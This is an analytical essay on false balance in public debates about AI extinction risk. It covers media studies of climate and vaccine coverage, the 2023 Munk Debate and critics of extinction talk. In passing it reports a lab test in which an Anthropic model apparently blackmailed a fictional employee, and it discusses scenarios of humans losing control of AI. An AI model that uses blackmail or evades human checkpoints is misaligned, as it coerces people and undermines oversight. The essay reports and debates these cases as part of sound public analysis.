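# False balance and the legitimacy question in public debates on AI extinction

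## What false balance is and how the charge reached AI debates

False balance means presenting two positions as evenly matched when the evidence, or informed opinion, strongly favours one. Scientists and media scholars used the idea to criticise coverage of climate change and vaccines, in which reporters would quote a researcher, quote someone who rejected the research, and leave readers to conclude that the truth lay somewhere in between. Critics now bring the same charge against public debates on whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Organisers of these debates typically seat people who think AI poses an existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) opposite people who think it does not.

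Critics on both sides accuse public debates on AI extinction of false balance. Some say the format presents science fiction as one side of a scientific dispute. Others say it gives the same standing to careless dismissals of a real danger. Both groups object to legitimacy conferral, the standing that a view or speaker gains from an invitation, a platform or a reply, regardless of what anyone then says.

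### The norm of balance

Reporters usually commit false balance while trying to be fair. Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, explained why in her 2005 Nieman Reports article *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. Journalists can rarely determine what is true. A science writer may cover nanotechnology and stem cells in the same month, and readers react badly when a reporter declares one side of a dispute right. Journalists have instead come to rely on objectivity, which means reproducing each source's claim accurately, and balance, which means including all the claims when they can't tell which is correct.

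Dunwoody thought these rules deserved respect, and she saw the problem in how readers interpret the stories that result. In practice, reporters present two contrasting claims rather than "all the claims." They mean to tell readers that the truth is somewhere in the story, but when researchers gave people balanced stories, the readers concluded that nobody knows what is true.

The balance rule works tolerably well in politics, since no body of evidence settles how much a country should tax its rich. Grimes (2019), in *A dangerous balancing act*, accepts equal treatment for matters of opinion but rejects it for scientific questions, where evidence is supposed to decide between positions. Boykoff (2007) studied American newspaper and television coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2004 and concluded that the taste for personal stories, drama and novelty shapes how journalists apply the rule.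 A dispute between two people suits those preferences better than a long assessment report does.

Dunwoody's remedy was weight-of-evidence reporting, in which the reporter still accurately quotes contrasting views but also finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience. Her example was a 2005 story in the journal *Science* on whether melting ice could shut down the ocean circulation that warms Europe. The writer, Richard Kerr, gave space to scientists who still feared a collapse but made it clear that most specialists expected a slowdown at worst. The BBC adopted a similar rule, which it calls due weight, after its governing body criticised it in 2011 for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change. Both approaches assume that expert opinion leans clearly enough one way for a reporter to identify it.

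### Climate change in the American press

The best-known numbers on false balance come from Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers (the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*) for "global warming" between 1988 and 2002, leaving out opinion pieces and letters. They found 3,543 news stories and read every sixth one, 636 in all.

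They then sorted the stories that dealt with humanity's part in the warming into four classes: those that presented only the case that humans were contributing, those that presented both sides but leaned towards that case, those that gave the two sides roughly equal attention, and those that presented both but leaned towards doubt. They judged the stories against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, so a story that gave both sides roughly equal attention counted as biased.

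Of the 340 stories that took up the question, 53% were balanced in this sense. Another 35% gave both sides but leaned towards the human contribution, which the researchers thought closest to the science. The two remaining classes held about 6% each. (The 53% is often taken as a share of all climate coverage. It is a share of the 340.)

In 1988 and 1989 most stories reflected the scientists' view. Balanced accounts predominated from 1990, when the Panel published its first assessment. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to the politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptical spokespeople who had become available to quote. Newsrooms that always want a second side will print one that somebody has paid to provide, and some of the supply was deliberate. An industry plan leaked in 1998 proposed to recruit and train sympathetic scientists, with a media budget of $600,000, and to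 measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

Boykoff and Boykoff also coded what the papers wrote about remedies. Of 367 relevant stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. The researchers counted this as bias too because, they argued, scientists agreed on the need for mandatory action. In Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), the science journalist John Fleck granted that they had found a real problem in how reporters described the science, but rightly objected that they had conflated it with the separate question of what ought to be done. How fast to cut emissions depends on costs and on who should bear them, which knowledge of the atmosphere does not settle. The 78% is therefore mostly evidence of a policy dispute, unlike the 53%, which is good evidence of false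 balance.

The press has also changed since. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covers 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90% reflected the scientific view. Another 150, fewer than 6%, gave the two sides equal weight, and 113 denied or played down the human role. The mix of newspapers differs from the earlier study, and this sample includes letters and editorials, so the fall from 53% to 6% is not an exact measurement. Still, people who cite climate coverage as a current example of false balance are often describing a problem that most of these newspapers had largely corrected.

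### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with an unusual bowel syndrome. *Towards a better map*, by Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, points out that the Lancet paper gave no evidence that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) caused autism. Wakefield made the connection himself, and at a press conference he recommended three separate injections, which none of his co-authors endorsed. *The Lancet* later retracted the paper, and Britain's medical regulator struck him off the medical register.

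Speers and Lewis (2004), in *Journalists and jabs*, examined 521 British news stories that mentioned MMR between late January and mid-September 2002. By then several studies had found no link between the vaccine and autism, and most health experts backed it, so journalists turned to parents for an opposing side. Of the parents they quoted, 67% opposed the vaccine and 13% supported it, though most British parents were still having their children vaccinated. Journalists would set a public health doctor citing population statistics against a mother with a child on her knee. Specialist science or medical correspondents wrote only a fifth of the stories.

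Speers and Lewis also commissioned two surveys of about a thousand people each. In April 2002, 39% thought the evidence was equal on both sides, and by October 53% did. Only 23% of the October respondents knew that the weight of evidence favoured the vaccine's supporters. Two surveys with no comparison group cannot show that balanced stories caused the belief that the evidence was equal. That would take experiments. Much of the coverage was also unbalanced. About 70% of stories mentioned the supposed link with autism, while fewer than a third of broadsheet stories mentioned evidence that the vaccine was safe.

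Curtis Brainard's *Sticking with the truth* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2013) cites work by Christopher Clarke of Cornell University, who classed 60% of British and 49% of American newspaper articles on vaccines and autism from 1998 to 2006 as balanced. Clarke's category included articles that mentioned both views or neither, so his percentages are not comparable to the Boykoffs' 53%.

The vaccine case also shows that evidence becomes settled at a particular time. *A Broken Trust* (Gross, 2009) follows a safety panel set up in 2000 by the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser to the American government. The panel first found no evidence that MMR caused autism across the population, but could not rule out an effect in some small group of children. It judged the evidence on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in other vaccines, too weak to decide. By 2004 it had reviewed more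 than 200 studies and unanimously found no evidence of a causal link for either MMR or thimerosal. An even-handed article on thimerosal was arguably accurate before that work was done, but no longer accurate in 2005. Brainard admits that the *Review* itself ran a piece that year advising that it was too soon to close the question.

He also warns that people who have learned to spot false balance can become too quick to see it. After the Wakefield affair, a Finnish researcher faced months of ridicule from colleagues for suggesting that a flu vaccine, Pandemrix, had caused narcolepsy in children. Other studies then confirmed the link.

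### What the charge requires

A charge of false balance is fair only if the evidence is settled, or expert opinion is at least heavily lopsided, and the presentation hides this from the audience. Equal treatment is accurate when the question is open, and quoting a dissenter is weight-of-evidence reporting if the presenter makes clear that the evidence is settled. A debate organiser can therefore answer the charge by showing either that experts are divided or that the audience was told where most of them stand.

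Ordinary disagreement among experts fails the first condition. Specialists who accept that humans are warming the planet may still disagree about ocean currents, and an evenly split panel on that question misleads nobody. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, criticizes coverage of the American president's September 2025 warnings against taking the painkiller in pregnancy because it presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. The review asks journalists to distinguish disagreements among scientists from cases where a politician contradicts the evidence.

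People also confuse false balance with the fallacy that the truth must lie in the middle. False balance is a fault in what an organiser or reporter presents, while the fallacy is a mistake in the listener's reasoning. A listener commits it if he hears one speaker put the chance of catastrophe at zero and another put it at one half, and concludes that it is a quarter. False balance makes this mistake more tempting, but either can occur without the other.

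One side arguing badly also does not make a debate falsely balanced. After the Toronto debate described below, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion titled *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* focused on whether a speaker had relied mainly on past false alarms or had offered reasons specific to AI. That complaint is about performance, and better preparation would address it, but preparation would not fix a line-up that misrepresents expert opinion.

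Live debates raise the second condition more sharply than newspapers do. A reporter can add a sentence on what most specialists think, but a staged debate gives both sides equal seats and time. Grimes refuses invitations to debate climate deniers and anti-vaccine activists for this reason, and he adds that the format tends to reward rhetorical skill and a readiness to lie. But the first condition plainly holds in both of his examples, and applying his policy to AI assumes that it holds there too.

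### The parties to the AI dispute

Climate coverage had roughly two camps, but the debate over AI and extinction has at least three. Much of the confusion about who is lending legitimacy to whom comes from treating the debate as two-sided.

Risk proponents argue that advanced AI poses a serious existential risk. They generally want governments to regulate the most capable systems, and some want development to pause. AI ethics critics focus on harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and disinformation, and object to the attention extinction receives. Many make the distraction claim, that worry about a hypothetical catastrophe draws attention and action away from people AI is hurting now. A third camp, sceptics who favour faster development, considers the fear of extinction unfounded and sees the main danger in slowing down a useful technology.

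Many ethics critics are also risk sceptics, so in a debate on whether AI might wipe out humanity, they side with people who want to build it faster. But they would usually be closer to the risk proponents in a debate on regulating AI companies, since both want tighter rules.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

The debate that best shows the problem took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, chose the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* reports that the event sold out Roy Thomson Hall. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila research institute, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke for the resolution. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio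 and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The audience voted before and after the debate, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* reports a three-point swing against the resolution.

The host, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before they went on stage, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, published the conversations. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: a system that pursues a goal at odds with ours, a malicious person with a very capable system, and a slow loss of control as companies and armies that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that do not. He complained of "denialism" among researchers and mentioned people who expected superhuman AI within two years. Bengio thought it might take three years or thirty, and that work to prevent misuse or loss of control should start now either way.

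LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He argued that nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He conceded that the language models of the day were intrinsically unsafe and would remain so if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, but he did not believe it would.

Mitchell made a different case, that the press had exaggerated what AI systems could do. She cited the report that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, when by her account a human had prompted it at every step. She thought AI could spread disinformation, magnify bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this came close to extinction. She also said it was "great marketing" for a company to suggest that its product might destroy humanity.

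The two debaters against the resolution were sceptical of the extinction fear for different reasons. LeCun had confidence in engineers, while Mitchell doubted the hype. Of the four debaters, she came closest to the AI ethics critics, but unlike many of them, she worried that talk of extinction might deprive people of some of AI's benefits, and she was optimistic about regulation. No seat went to someone who thought that present harms were the real subject and the resolution was a distraction.

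An AI ethics critic can object that this debate presented extinction, which she considers speculation, as one side of a scientific controversy, with two distinguished professors supporting it. A risk proponent can object that the same debate promoted complacent denial by giving half the evening to reassurance that he thinks the evidence does not support. If false balance means hiding that the evidence favors one side, they cannot both be right about the same event, although both can be wrong. The answers to four questions determine which of them, if either, is right.

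- Is there an expert consensus to misrepresent? If AI researchers are widely split, as surveys of them can help to show, two seats a side may be a fair picture and neither complaint is about false balance in the strict sense.
- Does a shared stage lend credibility to a weak position? Speers and Lewis's surveys suggest that balanced coverage can do this, and experiments on balanced coverage test it more directly.
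- Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms? This bears mainly on the ethics critics' complaint. They could lose the argument about consensus and still have good reason to object if the distraction claim is true.
- Does refusing to take part work better than turning up? Paul Offit, an American vaccine specialist, turned down every request to appear with the actress Jenny McCarthy, who blamed vaccines for her son's autism. When CNN gave her a programme on the subject in 2008, Gross reports, no scientist was there to challenge her.

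## The complaint that debates dignify extinction fears

Most objections to giving extinction fears a public platform concern open letters, Senate panels, newspaper interviews and a documentary, rather than debates specifically. But the reasons behind them also apply to debates, and together they form a five-step argument.

1. Nobody has good evidence that AI could wipe out humanity.
2. A two-sided event treats the fear as half of a serious question anyway.
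3. Audiences infer that the fear is serious, whoever wins on the night.
4. AI companies gain, because a product that might end the world sounds immensely powerful.
5. People whom AI is already hurting lose attention to a danger that may never come.

No single critic sets out the whole argument, and some who defend one part of it would reject another.

### The evidence for the fear

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said in a June 2023 *MIT Technology Review* article, reposted by Low (2023), that there was no more evidence for existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. She compared the warnings to ghost stories. A month earlier, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had left Google and begun to warn about the technology. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded by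 complaining about "sci-fi" dressed up as science, when other experts had been warning for years about harm already under way.

Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects to having to supply the evidence herself. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that when she tells reporters "magical machine gods" do not exist, they ask her how she knows. She thinks they should be asking somebody else. Her complaint applies well to debates, which give each side half the time and ask the audience who was more convincing, so a speaker who thinks the fear has no basis must still produce reasons against it. She is right that nobody has to disprove a machine god. But most people who warn about the risk make a weaker claim, that people might lose control of systems more capable than they are. Requiring proof in advance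 would also rule out precautions against anything that has not happened yet.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, does give reasons for doubting that AI threatens human extinction. It responded to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released on 30 May 2023, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Risk proponents often argue that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. The essay replies that intelligence does not determine which species survive. It points out that in the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

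They then list the ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its climate or habitat. They argue that none of these fits AI. People supply AI with its power, chips and raw materials. A machine could kill on a large scale only if people gave it control of weapons, and people also control its effect on the climate. A system that wanted to do without humans would first need automated mines, factories, shipping and power stations. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

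The whole argument depends on people using the checkpoints. Richards and colleagues consider whether a machine could persuade people to build what it needs, and recommend working on present-day scams and manipulation. That does not answer Tegmark's worry that competition will push companies and armies to hand decisions to machines, knowingly passing every checkpoint as they do so.

The essay also concedes more than its title suggests. It calls extinction extremely unlikely but not impossible, supports continuing some research on it, and grants that discussing it may draw attention to AI safety. It objects to ranking extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. People can reasonably debate how likely a disaster is and how high it should rank, so the essay, the most detailed sceptical case among these critics, gives little support to the view that the subject is unworthy of discussion.

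Other critics concede much less. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) played and answered clips from a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that the American senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. One panellist, the AI researcher David Krueger, said he would be surprised if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) took twenty years. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said she would be surprised too, because she thinks it will never happen. In her view, the AI agents he described are text-generating programs that somebody has connected to other software.

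Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, added that benchmark scores reveal little about real work. Her example was a coding test on which the best score rose from 2% in late 2023 to nearly 94%. She also dismissed Krueger's statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code, but the statement was substantially right. AI now writes most of the code at these companies and does a growing share of their research. One can accept this and still doubt that it leads to extinction, but Whittaker's comparison with 1950 is harder to defend than it was in 2023.

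### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

In July 2023 Bender wrote a post about two conversations with journalists who had asked her about the apparent "schism" between people who fear that AI will go rogue and people who study the harm it does now. In her answer, quoted by the trade digest OODA Loop, she argued that there was no schism because the two groups had never been one. She called the framing "ahistorical" and noted that commentators who present the two positions as a debate call one "AI Safety" and the other "AI ethics".

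By her argument, seating two speakers opposite each other in a staged debate suggests that they represent two schools within one discipline that have studied the same question and reached different answers. If one group has been studying biased software and the other has been imagining hostile machines, they have no shared question, but an audience that sees them on one stage will assume they do.

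Bender's history describes the ethics critics and the risk proponents better than it describes the people who debated in Toronto. Bengio and LeCun come from the same field and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. The article that Low reposted reported that the warnings had split that field, with LeCun calling them "preposterously ridiculous". "Schism" is a fair word for the split among those three men, but Bender can reasonably object when a journalist applies it to her too.

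### How a fear becomes respectable

According to an extract in OODA Loop, the same *MIT Technology Review* article said that public discussion had moved from funny chatbots to human extinction in six months, and that an extreme view had become a mainstream talking point. Fortune (2026) described the process critics fear, in which people repeat a fringe idea until it seems normal and then sensible. It reported that the claim that AI could cause extinction had circulated for years among AI researchers and on the forums of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, but had been largely absent from the Senate. By September 2026, Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the labs increasingly heard the warnings as a safety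 alarm.

Extinction fears were certainly repeated, but little of the repetition seems to have come from debates. Hinton's resignation, the May 2023 statement and Senator Sanders's interest all reached far more people than a debate in a Toronto hall, and none of them involved an opponent. Sanders's panel had no sceptic. One speaker, Zeng Yi, disagreed with Krueger about the outlook, but only because he hoped that a superintelligence might be altruistic.

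Bender complained that Sanders cited "many scientists" and ignored all the scientists who think the idea is nonsense. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher and the guest on that episode, said there was an overwhelming scientific consensus against it. Surveys of researchers are relevant to her claim. If she is right, Sanders's panel badly misrepresented the experts by leaving one side out. Adding a sceptic would have fixed the omission but produced the kind of event that other critics call false balance. An organiser can satisfy both complaints only by choosing another subject, which Bender and Hanna would probably prefer.

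### Extinction as advertising

Gebru expands on Mitchell's point that extinction talk makes good marketing. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic advertise faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators. She told Duran that the warnings carry a coded message that the good people will bring utopia if they control the machine, but the world will end if anybody else does.

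The journal *Nature* made a similar case in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, the editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to build it, and that this competition attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) is a reply to the editorial.

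The fullest version of this complaint comes from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have done something new by directing attention away from documented harm and towards a much larger hypothetical one. He points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken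 much of the European Union's AI Act.

This chronology suggests that the warning contributed to the weaker law but does not show it, and Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned the strategy together. He also attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to Richards and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety released it and some of the field's top experts signed it. Von der Leyen would still have had a warning to repeat if the company heads had not been involved.

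Several facts count against the idea that extinction talk is mainly salesmanship. Industry figures have been among its loudest critics, including LeCun while he was at Meta and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who called the discussion "an absurd use of our time". A Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry, which had a real catastrophe to talk about, always played it down, as most sellers of dangerous products would. The warnings also do not always weaken the case for regulation. Sanders concluded from them that government should ban superintelligence, which is not a result a company would want from its publicity.

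Gebru's account is also difficult to test. She told Duran that the companies had been stepping up the rhetoric ahead of selling shares to the public, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to sell. Neither choice is evidence for the motive she describes if that motive explains both.

Other critics infer that the signatories are insincere from what they have not done. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that industry leaders who believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone would shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. Richards and colleagues similarly ask why believers do not want to stop all AI research or bomb the data centres. This is a reasonable challenge to a chief executive who signs a warning and goes back to work, but it does not apply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and co-founder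 of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has called for a shutdown and for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Yet critics treat those proposals as proof that he is too extreme to have on screen, which means that people who warn of extinction can be dismissed whether or not they call for drastic measures.

Some writers on the left have rejected the advertising argument too. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips takes on the charge of "criti-hype", which is criticism that inflates a technology's power and so helps its sellers. He agrees that companies exaggerate but thinks the dangers are real anyway. That seems right, because a company may profit from a true claim, and only examining the claim itself can show whether it is true.

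### The people who lose attention

The ethics critics base their moral case on the distraction claim. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes Whittaker's concern that some existential arguments imply a risk isn't large enough to matter until it threatens the most privileged people. On this view, low-wage workers already live with AI's effects. According to El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Whittaker went further at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025 and said that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation. His only reference is a livestream link, so the wording is unconfirmed.

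Richards and colleagues explain that the loss would come about because governments pass a limited number of laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to. Rules designed for one danger may also make another harder to address. For example, restricting the release of open-source models makes sense to someone who fears a rogue AI loose on the internet, but it may hinder transparency and protect monopolies.

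*Nature*'s editors also complained that doomsday talk allows a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate discussion of AI and leaves other communities out. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Bender and Hanna noted that everyone on Sanders's panel was a man.

AlgorithmWatch has also published a milder version of this complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) state that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object that extreme positions, from AI as saviour to AI as destroyer, drive too much of the debate. Someone who holds this view could have no objection to an event about long-term risk, provided the organiser does not fill it with the two extremes.

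The critics mostly assert that attention to extinction has displaced attention to present harm, though this is an empirical question. Their explanation of how it could happen is plausible. It is also the only part of the five-step argument that would still hold if the fear of extinction were well founded, because even a true warning can draw limited attention away from other problems.

### The AI Doc

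Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accuses the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* of false balance in her Techdirt article *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. The film opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. One of its directors, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father, and he interviews prominent people in AI to learn whether he should bring a child into the world. Weiss-Blatt says false equivalence is built into the way the film tells its story.

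The film's cast represented more than two sides. Weiss-Blatt's own list includes Yudkowsky and several others who fear extinction, enthusiasts for rapid development, the heads of three leading AI companies, and critics of present harms, among them Bender, Gebru and the journalist Karen Hao. Her better objections concern how the film handles these people. It opens with the most frightening predictions, seldom challenges anybody, and ends by asking viewers to join a campaign. She quotes another reviewer who thought the first half resembled a long advertisement for the technology, with so little resistance to either the gloomiest or the most excited speakers. These faults could occur with any cast, and tougher questions would have fixed most of them.

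Weiss-Blatt identifies three false or misleading claims in the film. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts to get that result. A second speaker claims that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, and Weiss-Blatt lists the many laws that already apply to AI. Hao warns that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers that data centres in one dry Arizona county used about 905 million gallons in a year, while its golf courses used 29 billion. She adds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

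Weiss-Blatt shares the ethics critics' contempt for extinction talk, but her attack on Hao shows that she is not their ally. Gebru and Kayser-Bril think such talk benefits AI companies, while Weiss-Blatt thinks it benefits activists. She notes that the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder Tristan Harris features heavily in the film, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work on AI risk. *Nature*'s editors worried that doomsday talk would push nations into a race for AI, whereas Weiss-Blatt ends by warning that China is racing ahead while Western filmmakers indulge in gloom.

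Only the blackmail story has much to do with whether AI could cause extinction, and correcting it removes one piece of evidence without settling the question. She asserts that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side and quotes another writer who says the pessimists have none, but the review spends far more words on the pessimists than on the evidence.

Tegmark told the same blackmail story at Sanders's event, and nobody on the panel disputed it in the clip that Bender and Hanna played. Bender corrected it on her podcast, calling the experiment a piece of interactive fiction. A sceptic on the panel could have made that correction to the audience that had just heard the story.

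### The argument from credentials

Weiss-Blatt's main example of false balance is the pairing of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, with Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt introduces as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Credentials are higher-order evidence, which bears on how seriously to take a speaker rather than on whether the claim is true. They deserve some weight because most of the audience cannot judge the technical arguments. But Weiss-Blatt does not report what Li thinks about extinction, so she ranks the two people without ranking their positions.

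The complaint also depends on picking Yudkowsky as the example. Her Techdirt review mentions neither Hinton nor Bengio, who both won the Turing Award, helped invent the methods that current AI relies on, and take the danger seriously. When an organiser seats Bengio opposite LeCun, as the Munk Debates did, both men have the credentials to be there. The sceptics also include other eminent researchers. In June 2023 Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf, Sepp Hochreiter and others wrote in The Conversation that superhuman AI was an even more speculative idea than AI with general human abilities. The Noema essay has four authors, three of whom belong to Mila, Bengio's own institute.

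Hanna has a more interesting answer to Hinton and Bengio, which accepts their scientific credibility but holds that they have become "lost in the sauce". She argues that their alarm reflects what people deep in AI research think, whereas others have been evaluating the actual harms. She has a point, since building neural networks doesn't make anyone an authority on how societies behave. But a forecast of extinction depends both on what future systems will be able to do and on how institutions will respond, and Hinton and Bengio know a great deal about the first. Her argument would also disqualify LeCun's reassurances and remove most of Li's advantage over Yudkowsky.

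Some critics question the speakers' motives instead. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender and Hanna's podcast, asked Sanders to stop taking cues from "AI Doomers like Hinton and others with vested industry interests", although Hinton had left Google by then. An article for the LPE Project criticised Sanders for meeting Yudkowsky, whose institute the billionaire Peter Thiel had helped to fund. Audiences should know who pays a speaker, and organisers can easily tell them. This information gives listeners reason to check the speaker's arguments carefully, which they can still do at a public debate.

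### What the critics will debate

These critics do appear with people who fear extinction. Bender and Gebru are in *The AI Doc*. Whittaker sat beside Tegmark at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026) records considerable agreement between them. Both thought AI companies faced too little oversight. Tegmark wanted binding safety standards like those for medicines, while Whittaker blamed the handful of companies that control data and computing power. She even used the phrase "existential threat" to describe AI agents that need such deep access to a phone or computer that they could defeat Signal's privacy protections.

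The Davos session was about ethical dilemmas in AI, so Whittaker could say what she thought the problem was. The Toronto resolution would have made her choose between two sides she rejects. Morgan Sung, who interviewed Bender and Hanna for the Californian broadcaster KQED, reports that their book *The AI Con* describes boosters and doomers as two groups. An ethics critic who dislikes both would have had to argue alongside LeCun in Toronto. If her side wins, the organisers announce that the audience does not think AI is an existential threat, and newspaper readers may well take that to mean AI is safe.

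This objection to the resolution is stronger than the objection to the stage, and it doesn't depend on extinction being absurd. Whoever picks the question decides which concerns the audience will hear about. But that doesn't make the question a bad one. Any debate on a single resolution leaves out people who would rather discuss something else, and a speaker for the negative can use her time to argue that another problem matters more.

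## The complaint that debates dignify dismissal of the risk

Risk proponents can make the opposite complaint, that debates give undeserved equal time to the confident claim that AI will not destroy us. Nobody knows how to guarantee control of a machine more capable than its makers, some of the people who invented the underlying methods are worried, and nobody could undo a fatal mistake, so anyone who calls the danger negligible needs very strong reasons. If an organiser seats that person opposite Bengio, the audience may conclude that half of the experts have looked into the matter and found nothing wrong. Voters who believe this will put less pressure on governments, and companies will carry on building.

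Risk proponents have written a good deal about why dismissing the danger is unreasonable, but very little about whether debates make dismissal respectable.

### The comparison with tobacco and climate denial

In 2018 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, published two papers comparing doubts about superintelligence with organised denial. In the first, he warned that such doubts could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. His model was the tobacco industry's strategy, later copied by fossil fuel and chemical companies, of avoiding regulation by calling the science unresolved.

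He thought the strategy might work even better for AI. Many of the people best able to judge the risk also build the technology, as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had studied whether it caused cancer. Mainstream computer scientists already doubted superintelligence for their own reasons, so companies would not have to pay for sceptics. Experiments also can't settle what a machine that doesn't exist yet would do.

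Baum found only hints of this and did not claim that it had happened. The hints included academics protecting their field's reputation after earlier cycles of hype and funding cuts, and reassuring remarks from company leaders like Mark Zuckerberg. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and much of the argument took place in scholarly journals in a constructive tone. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right. He also raised the possibility that companies would voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, which is close to what Gebru and Kayser-Bril now allege.

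The second paper, Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), deals with false balance directly. Baum wanted to steer journalists towards questions that are really open, which might include the role of nuclear power in the case of global warming, and how far governments should regulate or what values designers should give the machine in the case of superintelligence. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper contrasts debates on such questions with "debates on whether misinformation might actually be correct".

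This advice only helps an organiser who can tell which claims are misinformation. Baum's clear example of misinformation was a statement by the psychologist Steven Pinker that, as far as Pinker knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. A survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university. But Baum listed whether superintelligence would be dangerous among the live disputes. He asked for extra caution before calling any claim about superintelligence false, and found "rather little consensus" among experts. By his standard, the Munk Debate was not falsely balanced, although a debate on whether anyone is building AGI would be.

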